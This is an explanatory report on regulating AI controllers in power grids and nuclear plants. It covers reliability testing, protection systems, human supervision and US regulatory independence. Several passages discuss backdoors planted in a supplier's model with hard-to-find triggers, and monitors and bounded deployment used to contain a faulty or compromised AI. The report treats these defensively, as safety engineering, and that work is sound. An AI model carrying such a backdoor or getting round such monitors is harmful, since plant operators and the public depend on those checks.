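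A developer can monitor the users of a commercial model and ban those who misuse it, but it loses that control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded a copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading commercial ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. NIST reported that in a later US government test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Restrictions on developers may therefore give infrastructure operators months to prepare, but probably not years.

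#### The barriers that remain

To do serious physical damage, an attacker who uses AI still has to get into the operator's network, cross from there into the control network, and defeat any safety devices. Staff must also fail to take over by hand. Manual operation may be a weaker barrier than it looks, since only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain it for more than 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

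The most useful rules against this route would make operators change default passwords, take controllers off the internet, separate their networks and practise manual operation, whereas a licence for AI controllers would do nothing about it. A civilian regulator can impose all four rules, and governments can also restrict the most capable models.

### A local failure spreads

A small failure in an electricity grid can become a large one because power shifts onto other lines when one line fails. If those lines overload, they disconnect too. The outage then disrupts other sectors, since water pumps, mobile phone masts and railways need electricity.

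Thapa and colleagues looked for ways in which AI could make such failures spread further. They sorted 226 sources under five questions:

- what new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders
- how attackers can get in through data, models and suppliers
- how failures spread between systems
- whether people stay in control
- whether organisations can respond.

They describe four ways AI could help a failure spread. AI can create new connections between systems, for example when a faulty demand forecast changes which power stations run and strains distant equipment. It can act too fast for people to intervene. Many operators can depend on the same model and so share its flaws, which is the risk calculated earlier for the US reactor fleet. Finally, AI that protects equipment can make a disturbance worse, particularly if several protective systems react to one another.

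The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows that power stations disconnecting to protect themselves can bring down a grid, even without AI. As the voltage rose, stations disconnected, which removed equipment that had been helping to hold the voltage down. The voltage then rose further and more stations disconnected. The grid collapsed about half a minute after the first large loss of generation. A person reviewing and approving an AI system's recommendations could not have stopped it in time. Investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack.

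There is little evidence that AI would make such events more likely. The review describes the empirical evidence as sparse, and only 23 of its sources dealt with the spread of failures, compared with 157 on new abilities for attackers and defenders. These counts show how much researchers have written about each topic, not how often failures or attacks happen. The review also concentrates on large general-purpose models, although a small forecasting model used by every grid company in a region could create some of the same connections. The evidence suggests that AI-driven cascades are plausible, but nobody can yet estimate how likely they are.

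The barriers against spreading failures include spare capacity, equipment that cuts off a failing area, and power stations that can restart without help from the grid. Ensuring that these are sufficient requires rules for the whole grid, such as NERC's reliability standards, and a body, civilian or not, that can see which sectors depend on the same AI supplier.

### Reactor accidents and long blackouts

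Official figures for past disasters suggest that a long blackout can be comparable in cost to a nuclear meltdown, which is what people usually imagine when they think of an infrastructure catastrophe.

| Event | People affected | Deaths | Official cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | More than 150,000 evacuated | About 2,300 linked by the prefecture to evacuation and the disaster's aftermath | ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion (2016) |
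| Texas winter storm and power cuts, 2021 | More than 4.5 million without power, some for four days | 246 from the storm, mostly from cold | $80–130 billion |
| North American blackout, 2003 | About 50 million without power, a few areas for up to four days | No official total | $4–10 billion in the United States |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Fukushima's deaths include people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, and the Texas costs include damage from the storm itself. Even so, the two blackouts show that season and length can matter more than the number of people affected. The 2003 blackout affected about ten times as many people as the Texas power cuts but cost perhaps a tenth as much, partly because it happened in summer and most people had power again within two days.

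Newer research also suggests that the worst nuclear accident would be less deadly than earlier estimates. The 1975 NRC estimate that Ortega uses, with up to 3,000 early deaths, predates decades of work on how severe accidents develop. In 2012 the NRC published detailed models of such accidents at two US plants. It found that radioactive material would escape later and in smaller amounts than older studies had assumed, giving people time to leave, and that the risk of early deaths from radiation was close to zero. These models did not cover sabotage, so they are weaker evidence of safety against a skilled attacker who disables several safety systems together.

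The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the emergencies it prepares for, included the loss of the whole electricity grid. Everyone without a backup generator would lose power at once. Phones, water, sewage, fuel and gas would also be disrupted, and restoring critical services could take months if the grid was badly damaged. The register's scenario for a cyberattack on a civil nuclear site was much milder, with a controlled shutdown as a precaution. It treated a nuclear accident that releases radiation as a separate risk.

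Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?* reports a larger figure from the research organisation GovAI, which described an AI-assisted attack that cuts power to 100 million people for a week and costs $100 billion. This is a scenario rather than a prediction, and Snyder's newsletter is alarmist. Even in his account, GovAI considers smaller attacks more likely and does not expect a single attack to black out the whole United States.

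Nuclear power is the best-known danger, but probably not the worst case for AI in infrastructure. Unlike a blackout, a reactor accident can make land unusable for decades, but an AI error or attack has to get past several independent barriers to cause one. A grid, by contrast, can collapse in half a minute, and a week without power in a cold winter could kill far more people than the Texas storm did.

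The two dangers are also connected, because reactors need electricity for cooling after they shut down. At Fukushima, three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the backup power. Spain's reactors came through the 2025 blackout safely on diesel generators. US plants typically store about a week's worth of diesel and also have portable pumps and generators, but in a longer blackout they would depend on fuel deliveries from a region without power.

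## Whether an AI controller can be shown to be safe

The case for civilian licensing assumes that a utility can give its regulator good evidence that an AI controller is safe. Without that evidence, whoever is in charge has to forbid the controller or limit the damage it can do, and handing the decision to an intelligence agency would not produce the evidence.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, concludes that the reliability of AI components at present "cannot be shown to meet the levels expected of conventional technology". Adelard bases this conclusion on how machine learning works rather than on measured failures. Part of the argument is much older than modern AI and applies to any complex software.

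### How many tests would be enough

Suppose a utility wants to know how often its feedwater model would fail on a "demand", an occasion when the model has to respond, such as a sudden drop in the reactor's power. If the chance of failure on each demand is p and the tests are independent, the chance that the model passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) starts from this formula.

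The utility can then ask how large p could be before a clean run of n tests became an unlikely piece of luck. Engineers often set "unlikely" at 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small.

After n tests without a failure, the utility can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in n demands.

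| Target for the chance of failure per demand | Clean tests needed | Time on one simulator, at an hour per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |

If the model fails once, the utility would need about 47,000 tests, instead of 30,000, to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the utility retrains the model to correct the failure, it has to start counting again because the earlier tests were of a different model.

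Measuring failures per demand suits a shutdown system, which acts only in an emergency, but it can mislead for a controller that runs continuously. A model that adjusts a valve every second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so failing on 1 in 10,000 would mean eight or nine failures daily. Engineers therefore measure such a controller by failures per hour or per year. By the same rule, they would need about thirty years of operation without a dangerous failure to show that it fails dangerously less than once in ten years.

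*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar result by a different method, which starts from what an observer believes before the test. Someone with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. To be more confident, the observer needs evidence from outside the test.

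A developer's record provides only limited evidence that its next system will be safe. Suppose a company has built ten systems by the same method and all ten were reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past successes, gives an 11/12 chance that the eleventh will be too. A regulator would hardly license a reactor control system with a 1 in 12 chance of missing its reliability target. Mathematical proof can help with small programs, but it shows only that the software matches a written description, which may be wrong about the plant.

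These limits apply to conventional software too. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred operators from assuming that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

Supporters of AI controllers can answer the objection about the number of tests by running them in simulation. A hundred simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete 300,000 one-hour tests in 30 hours. The harder problem is whether the tests resemble the conditions the model will face in the plant.

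### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n rule works only if the tests are independent, the mix of events in them roughly matches real operation, and the model stays the same. All three conditions are hard to meet for AI controllers.

Plants spend nearly all their time in normal operation, so their records contain few accidents for training or testing a model. Suppose that a broken sensor and a grid disturbance coincide on 1 in 20,000 demands, and that the feedwater model always fails when they do. The model would still have a 22% chance of passing 30,000 representative tests without a failure. It would also meet the target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, despite failing when operators most needed it. If the sensors then aged and broke more often, the failure rate would rise without any change to the model.

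Engineers should add more of these rare events to the tests. But the tests will then no longer reflect how often each event really happens, so the utility has to estimate those frequencies separately. A simulator also includes only the physics its designers put into it. And 300,000 variations on 50 recorded events are much weaker evidence than 300,000 independent tests.

Testers of conventional software can often check values near a limit and infer what happens between them. Adelard explains that this inference fails for many AI models, which can go wrong on an input between two they handled correctly. An inspector who saw the feedwater model behave well at 60% and 70% power could not assume that it would do so at 65%.

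A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can usually work out which functions it affects and retest those, but retraining an AI model can change its behaviour anywhere. Even the order of the training data can matter. Adelard therefore expects almost any change to the data, the model or the training process to require complete retesting. It also considers it infeasible, in most cases, to justify the safety of a model that keeps learning in service.

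Failure rates estimated from random testing do not apply when someone is attacking the system. A fault that appears on one input in a million is rare if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. A hidden backdoor is even harder to find by testing, because whoever planted it chose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try. Experts hired to attack the model may find such faults, but their failure to find any does not establish the probability that none exist.

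#### Several models that vote

A utility could run three models and follow the majority, but how much this reduces the risk depends on whether the models fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs, in a system that runs once a second. If the programs fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 in a trillion, or roughly 1 in 100 million over an hour. If they tend to fail together, the hourly chance could be as high as about 1 in 100.

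The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the controllers fail independently, which nobody can confirm without the impossibly long tests that voting was meant to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separate teams tend to write programs that fail together because some inputs are harder than others. AI models could be even more alike if their developers trained them on the same plant's records. Voting may improve a controller, but it cannot justify the figure of 1 in 100 million.

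### Experiments on reactor control

Recent experiments suggest that AI can control a reactor well under the conditions its designers chose. In 2025 Leo Tunkle and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Idaho National Laboratory trained a reinforcement learning model to control a simulated microreactor, which is a very small reactor. The model turned drums at the edge of the core to adjust the reactor's power to changes in electricity demand. The researchers then compared it with a conventional controller.

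The AI followed short changes more closely than the conventional controller did. The conventional controller was more accurate in 300-minute runs, but the AI, which had trained only on short runs, still stayed within 1% of the target. The AI also performed better than the conventional controller when the researchers added random errors to the power readings.

These are good results for a controller, but they are weak evidence about safety. The simulation treated power as rising and falling together across the whole core, which is a common simplification. An average error of 1% also reveals little about the worst error in 30,000 runs. And since the conventional controller did better over five hours, a utility might reasonably ask why it should take on the harder task of showing that an AI controller is safe.

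The AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center also reported in 2022 that a model trained in simulation had controlled the 19 magnetic coils of a real experimental fusion device, issuing commands 10,000 times a second. This showed that a model trained in a simulator can work on hardware. But when control fails in such a device, the reaction stops, whereas a fission reactor's fuel keeps producing heat. The PUR-1 experiment is closer to the case in dispute, though it involved small adjustments to a low-power reactor that had its own protection.

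Efforts to turn working experiments into accepted safety arguments are only beginning. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing* (2026) describes work with the NRC in which researchers are trying an AI system on test equipment and checking how well it would meet a regulator's safety standards.

### Limiting what the AI can do

If a simpler system will always catch a feedwater model's dangerous mistakes, the utility does not have to prove that the model never makes them. Littlewood and Strigini recommended in 1993 that designers put safety functions into separate, simple subsystems. A device that closes a switch when the water falls below a fixed level has so few possible states that engineers can inspect its logic as well as test it. The device also does not change when the utility retrains the model.

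A protection system that works independently of the AI makes accidents much less likely. The expected number of accidents a year is then the number of dangerous errors the AI makes in a year, multiplied by the chance that the protection system fails on each. If the AI makes one dangerous error a year and the protection system fails 1 in every 10,000 times it is needed, the plant would have an accident about once in 10,000 years.

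To prove that figure by testing the AI alone, the utility would need about 30,000 years of clean operation. With separate protection, it has to show only that the AI makes fewer than one dangerous error a year, which takes about three years. The protection device must then meet the 1 in 10,000 figure, and it is simple enough for the utility to show that it does.

Adelard describes several ways to build such limits. A monitor can check that the model's inputs resemble its training data, and hand control to a person if they do not. Another can check the output and block any instruction outside a safe range. Adelard has less faith in monitors that rely on the model's own confidence score, because that score is not the probability that the answer is right.

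Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment" for AI agents that use other software, such as an assistant in a grid control room. The operator restricts the agent's permissions and connections, requires a person to approve certain actions, and keeps a way to undo them. A small utility could apply most of these limits without understanding how the model works.

Limiting a model to a narrow range leaves it less room to improve on a conventional controller. Adelard also points out that if engineers could specify the right output for every situation, they could write an ordinary program and would not need AI. Limits therefore work best where the safe range is easy to define but the best setting within it is hard to find. Adjusting a pump to save fuel may fit that description, but running an entire plant does not.

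### What the limits leave open

The protection works as well as calculated only if the assumptions behind the multiplication hold. The table shows what happens if the AI makes errors more often, or if some errors also disable the protection.

| Dangerous errors by the AI | Link with the protection | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | None | One in 100,000 years |
| One a year | None | One in 10,000 years |
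| One a week | None | One in about 190 years |
| One a year | 1% of errors also disable the protection | One in about 100 years |

In every row, the protection otherwise fails on 1 in 10,000 demands. A regulator that approved the protection but ignored the AI could therefore be badly wrong. Operators would need to count how often the protection steps in and stop using the model if the number rose too high. Each emergency shutdown also stresses equipment and takes a power station off the grid.

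The last row shows a common-cause failure, in which the AI and the protection fail for the same reason. They might read the same faulty sensor, or their designers might share a mistaken belief about the plant. Even a 1% overlap makes accidents about a hundred times more frequent than they would be without it. Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the protection its own sensors, power supply and design team. They should also check what is inside the protection, since Adelard expects ready-made industrial products to contain more and more code written by language models.

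Some damage can occur within the limits. A model that responds too strongly to small errors in a reading might wear out a valve by opening and closing it all day, without ever leaving the safe range. Two settings that are each safe alone may also be dangerous in combination. Checking each instruction by itself would miss both problems.

Shutting down a reactor is usually safe. Shutting down a grid is not a safe fallback, and power stations that disconnected to protect their equipment helped cause the Iberian blackout. Stopping the pumps at a waterworks avoids bursting a pipe but may leave a hospital without water. If one shared model made dozens of reactors shut down on the same winter evening, the country could lose its electricity even though every reactor's protection had worked correctly. Someone therefore has to set limits for the whole system as well as for each plant.

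### The OECD exercise

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) organised a mock safety case, the fullest international attempt so far to test these ideas with regulators present. The exercise ran from August to October 2025, according to the NEA's *International RegLab Project* (2025), and the agency published the findings in April 2026. Participants included nuclear regulators from Canada, France, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States, as well as operators and technology companies.

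OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes a hypothetical AI system that monitors real-time data from many sensors for abnormal behaviour. Its aims are to detect faults early, manage changes in the plant's risk, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify operation "closer to the limits and conditions of operation".

The last aim matters most here. A tool that only detects faults adds a check to a plant that is already safe without it. If the operator uses the same tool to justify running nearer to a limit, the plant loses some of its safety margin and relies on the AI to make up for it. The AI is still advisory, but a missed fault would be more dangerous.

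OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes how participants developed a mock case and worked through it in two workshops. The case covered safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards, the measures that keep nuclear material out of weapons. Participants saw benefits in earlier warnings and lower costs. They also concluded that where safety stakes are high, being able to explain an AI's output is not enough, and the plant would still need several independent layers of protection.

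For high-stakes decisions, participants suggested comparing the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only to supplement conventional analysis, Nuclear News reported. They also wanted independent checks on the data and strict limits to stop operators from using the AI in conditions it was not trained on. These suggestions resemble Adelard's, although the participants were discussing a monitor rather than a controller.

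The exercise produced expert opinion about a hypothetical system, not test results, and did not commit any regulator to a decision. Its most useful finding is probably that the technical justification remained a challenge even for a tool that does not control anything. The agency recommended working groups to develop guidance on testing AI and on the limits of its use. Further exercises planned for 2026 and 2027 include one on AI and cybersecurity.

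The ONR's own trial, which considered two systems that interpret images, had a more positive result. The ONR found no fundamental reason why either system would be incompatible with British rules. This is compatible with Adelard's pessimism because British rules let an operator argue that the whole installation is safe enough, even if nobody can demonstrate the reliability of its AI component. The ONR also suggests that operators may need extra protection when they first use a system, until they understand it better.

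### People as the last check

Regulators and companies often propose human supervision as the check on an AI controller. Experimental evidence suggests that this is a weak safeguard when the supervisor has other work to do and the automation is usually right.

In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simple computer simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing, apparently because they had learned not to trust the system. People did much better when watching for faults was their only task.

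Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found a similar effect in 1999. Students in a simulated cockpit responded correctly to 97% of events when they had only ordinary instruments. Students who also had a computer to prompt them responded to only 59% of events when the computer gave no prompt, even though the instruments showed all of those events.

Neither experiment used licensed reactor operators, who train for years and work in teams, so the percentages could be quite different in a real control room. They still give a sense of scale, since a supervisor who catches a third of dangerous errors, or even 82%, misses far more than a protection system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands.

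Reliable automation also makes the supervisor's job harder because she gets little practice at taking over. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) adds that people may have less time to respond as AI does more by itself. Adelard warns that companies sometimes keep a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame, and expect her to correct errors she cannot recognise.

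People are still valuable when events move slowly. In 2015, Ukrainian crews closed the circuit breakers by hand, which no preset limit could have done. A regulator should give more credit to a supervisor who has an hour to respond, independent instruments and regular practice than to one who has ten seconds and an "approve" button.

### What secret information could add

Intelligence about hostile states would reduce some of this uncertainty. If an agency learned that a foreign service had planted a backdoor in a supplier's model, and knew the trigger, engineers could confirm the backdoor with one test instead of hoping that one of 300,000 would reveal it. Even without the trigger, the agency could advise a regulator to reject the supplier. Information about attackers' methods would also help testers choose more realistic attacks.

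Engineers need tests, plant records and experiments with people to learn how the feedwater model will behave when a sensor breaks during a grid disturbance, which behaviour a retraining has changed, whether the AI and its protection share a hidden weakness, and how quickly a tired operator will notice a mistake. Secret files cannot answer these questions, and engineers can do most of the work without a security clearance. An agency's silence is also weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because the agency may not have discovered it.

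The designer of a protection system can avoid part of the intelligence problem by assuming that the AI will send the worst possible instruction at the worst possible moment. It then doesn't matter whether a foreign intelligence service or a software fault caused it. The designer still has to know whether an attacker who compromised the AI could also reach the protection system, perhaps with help from an employee. The NRC already makes this kind of judgement when it uses intelligence to set the design basis threat.

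## Secrecy and the independence of the regulator

The best argument for putting a security body in charge is that it can act quickly on secret evidence. Critics reply that secrecy also hides a regulator's mistakes, and that an agency which promotes or uses a technology has reasons to regulate it leniently.

Suppose the Energy Department approves an AI controller for a reactor that powers one of its weapons laboratories. In a test, the model closes the wrong valve after a sensor breaks. Officials classify the result because it would show an enemy how to disable the reactor. That may be sensible, but a company that buys the same model for a commercial plant will not hear about the fault, and no outside engineer can tell the department that its repair is inadequate. If the department has also promised to start the reactor by a certain date, its officials have a motive to call the fault minor.

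A regulator can keep secrets without having a conflict of interest. The NRC keeps the details of the design basis threat secret, but it owns no reactors and sells no electricity. Conversely, an agency with a stake in a technology can work openly.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took charge of American nuclear technology after the Second World War. Weapons were its first priority, as Guerra and Khlaaf recount in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to develop nuclear power, and the AEC then had to both encourage the new industry and license its reactors.

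The two jobs soon conflicted over safety information that contained no military secrets. In 1965 AEC experts updated a 1957 study of the worst possible reactor accident to account for the larger reactors that companies were ordering. The original study estimated up to 3,400 deaths, and the update estimated up to 45,000. The AEC did not release the update until 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. Around 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheated core. At the AEC's 1972 public hearings on its cooling rules, experts from its own laboratories testified to their doubts about the rules.

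By then many people considered the AEC's double role a disqualifying conflict of interest, according to Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI*. Congress abolished the agency in a 1974 law. In 1975 the NRC took over safety regulation, and a separate body that later became part of the Energy Department took over research and development (Grabaskas 2026, *DOE NE Regulatory Framework Modernization*).

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. The split had also left the weapons plants with the department that needed their output.

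### Naval reactors and weapons plants

The Naval Reactors programme, which Hyman Rickover built up from the late 1940s, designs and regulates the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. It is part of both the Navy and the Energy Department. It therefore has a stake in the technology it regulates, and much of its technical work is secret. Yet by its own count, its reactors have run for a total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident. Two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s, but the Navy did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

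Most of the evidence for this record comes from the Navy, so outside confirmation matters. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had spent years criticising the weapons plants. When it reviewed the Navy programme's laboratories and test reactors in 1991, it found no significant deficiencies in health, safety or environmental protection.

At Hanford, in Washington State, the government made plutonium for bombs from 1944 until the late 1980s. It left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. In December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in an experiment linked to detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind learned of it in 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of old records.

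At Rocky Flats, near Denver, workers shaped plutonium into bomb cores. Barrels of contaminated oil leaked outdoors for years, and the wind carried plutonium off the site. Residents found out only after a large fire in 1969 prompted independent scientists to test the soil. In 1989 the FBI raided the plant, and Rockwell, the company that ran it, later pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

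Some of the difference comes from the work itself. A naval reactor keeps its radioactive material inside sealed fuel, whereas the weapons plants dissolved fuel in acid and machined plutonium, which produced waste no matter how careful the managers were. The Soviet navy is a fairer comparison, since it ran similar reactors with at least as much secrecy. In 1961 a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 killed eight sailors within weeks, and in 1985 an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten. Both good and bad safety records are possible under secrecy and military control.

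Incentives probably explain more. American submariners sleep near the reactor, the Navy could lose a ship in an accident, and foreign ports would then turn nuclear vessels away. The weapons plants had to meet demands for plutonium, and much of the harm fell on people living nearby, who did not know about it and might not fall ill for decades. The head of Naval Reactors also serves for eight years, so an admiral who wants a ship back at sea cannot easily wait for a more lenient successor.

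The Navy also accepted some outside review. It sent its reactor designs to the AEC (and later the NRC) and to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts. The weapons plants had no comparable review. The Energy Department argued that the national law on hazardous waste did not apply to them, until a federal court rejected that argument in 1984.

An AI controller at a commercial plant would share some features with each programme. The operator would lose an expensive reactor in a serious accident, as the Navy would lose a ship. But a department under pressure to supply electricity quickly would be in a similar position to the managers at Hanford, who were under pressure to supply plutonium.

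### What the Safety Board can do

In 1988, as the damage at the weapons plants became public, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its staff hold security clearances and can inspect the Energy Department's defence sites, read secret documents and station people at the most important plants. The Board can hold public hearings and summon witnesses. When it finds a danger, it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Energy, who must accept or reject it in public. If the danger is severe and imminent, it also sends the recommendation to the president.

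But the Board cannot fine anyone, refuse a licence or shut a plant. It has no authority over naval reactors. Its remit is limited to defence facilities, so it probably does not cover the commercial test reactors the department has recently begun to approve.

The Board can expose safety problems without such powers, as it did at Hanford. In 2010 an engineer named Walter Tamosaitis lost his post on a project to treat the tank waste soon after he raised safety concerns. The Board investigated and reported in 2011 that managers were discouraging staff from speaking up. The department disputed some of the findings, but its own inspectors reached a similar conclusion the next year. The Board's oversight did not prevent an accident in New Mexico in 2014, when a drum of weapons waste burst in an underground store. The store stopped taking waste for nearly three years.

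The Board also depends on the government it watches. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the Board's access to information and sites, and Congress had to pass a law to restore that access. The Board needs at least three of its five members to issue a recommendation, so a president can weaken it by leaving seats empty.

### The orders of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed orders that gave part of the job of approving reactors to departments that want the reactors built. Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), gives the military reason that bases and national laboratories need power for AI computing and other missions, and an attack or a grid failure could cut it off. Trump told the Army to have a reactor running on a domestic base by 30 September 2028 and made the Army its regulator. The precedent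 is poor, since an explosion at the Army's SL-1 test reactor in Idaho killed its three operators in 1961.

Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), set up a pilot programme for private test reactors, including some outside the national laboratories. The order classes these reactors as research because they will not sell electricity, so the Energy Department oversees them instead of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

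| | Ordinary commercial licence | Energy Department pilot | Army programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves the reactor** | NRC | Energy Department | Army |
| **What the reactor is for** | Selling electricity | Testing a design | Powering a military base |
| **Source of the rules** | Regulations open to public comment | Regulations, plus internal orders that officials can change without public comment | An Army process that is still developing |
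| **The NRC's part** | It decides | It observes if the company asks | It observes if the company asks |

The pilot's design resembles that of the old AEC. For each applicant, the Secretary of Energy assembles a team that includes the offices with power to approve or oppose the application, and that same team must help the applicant get through the process quickly. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance reports that the department aims to review each main safety document within 45 days, and describes the department's staff as stretched.

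Trump wanted at least three pilot reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026), the department announced that four advanced reactors had met the deadline. Their success is good evidence that the new route is fast, but a first chain reaction is weak evidence of how safely a reactor will run for years.

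In a third order, Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), Trump argued that the NRC had protected Americans from remote risks while ignoring the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs" of doing so. He noted that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He told the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reduce its staff and rewrite its rules, but he also made it policy to maintain the country's reputation for nuclear safety.

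### Rules that only the companies saw

NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (January 2026) revealed that the Energy Department had revised more than a dozen internal orders for the pilot reactors and shared the new versions with the companies but not with the public. Officials cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. They removed the requirement to assign an engineer to each critical safety system, reduced record-keeping, and raised the radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation.

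The department replied that it was removing unnecessary rules without endangering safety, and that the companies had seen early copies as part of an "iterative effort". NPR's copies were marked "Approved" and had no sign that they were drafts. NPR requested the orders under the Freedom of Information Act, and in February it reported in *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) that they were now on a public website.

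The number of pages in the rules is a poor measure of safety, because old rules can be repetitive. The secrecy is harder to defend. The department was able to publish the orders within weeks of the first report, so national security evidently did not require keeping them secret. For months, companies with money at stake could comment on the changes while outside engineers had no chance to challenge them.

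The same thing could happen with AI. If the department allowed AI controllers in pilot reactors through an internal order, the companies might know the conditions long before anyone else did.

### What the NRC adds to a finished review

Companies that test a reactor under the Energy or Defense Department may later want an NRC licence to sell power from the same design. Under Executive Order 14300, the NRC must review only the new risks of commercial use, without revisiting risks the departments have already addressed.

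*Expectations for NRC Staff Involvement with Prospective NRC License Applicants* (Groom, 2025) sets out how NRC staff should take part while a department's review is under way. They may watch and ask questions if the company invites them, and share any concerns about the design, but they have no authority over the decision. The departments cannot give the NRC a company's documents without the company's approval. Camacho (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* that Brooke Poole Clark, a former NRC general counsel, welcomed the guidance as confirmation that nobody was displacing the NRC's licensing process.

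In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from the Departments of Energy and Defense. The agency promised to keep reviewing each application independently and added wording to confirm that safety standards would not change, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Opponents feared that some of the data would be classified, which would prevent the public from checking it. Supporters, including the reactor company Valar Atomics, considered the traditional route slow and expensive.

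FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told senators in May that the agency would not repeat a fuel test the Energy Department had already done, but did not directly explain how it would check the data. Reusing measurements is reasonable, because fuel melts at the same temperature whoever runs the test, but a judgement that a risk is acceptable can depend on who makes it. The NRC could learn a lot from the logs of an AI controller on a pilot reactor, including how often the protection system had to step in. It should not treat the Energy Department's approval of that controller as evidence, because the department was working to a deadline.

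### Fewer inspections and fewer staff

In March 2026 the NRC voted to inspect existing plants less. The changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The earlier requirement was 2,012 hours a year for each site, according to a commissioner's vote published by the NRC, so roughly 1,250 would remain. The changes also cut resources for security inspections by about half, as Morgan Lewis reported in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The two inspectors based at each plant will stay.

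The NRC justifies the inspection cuts by saying that plants perform better than they did in 2000 and that many inspections find very little. That evidence is ambiguous. Inspectors may find little because a plant no longer needs them, or because its staff know they are coming. Nilsen reports in *Trump has undermined the agency* that an NRC employee told CNN inspectors had caught significant problems the plants had missed. The employee did not, however, expect the cuts to cause a major accident.

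The cuts matter for AI because an inspector who reads an operator's section 50.59 review may be the only outsider to question an AI controller before it runs. The NRC plans to consolidate engineering inspections at plants that perform well, which could leave more of these reviews unread.

The agency also has fewer people to do the reading. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the senators in May that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. The White House has proposed cutting another 196 posts. Saunders, the analyst who complained about AI in four reactors, pointed out in a later op-ed for Fierce Network that licence fees cover more than 80% of the agency's budget, so the cuts save taxpayers little.

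In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner who had defended the agency's independence. The White House said a president could dismiss commissioners like any other appointee. At a meeting that summer, Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, told officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. The White House budget office can now review the NRC's safety rules.

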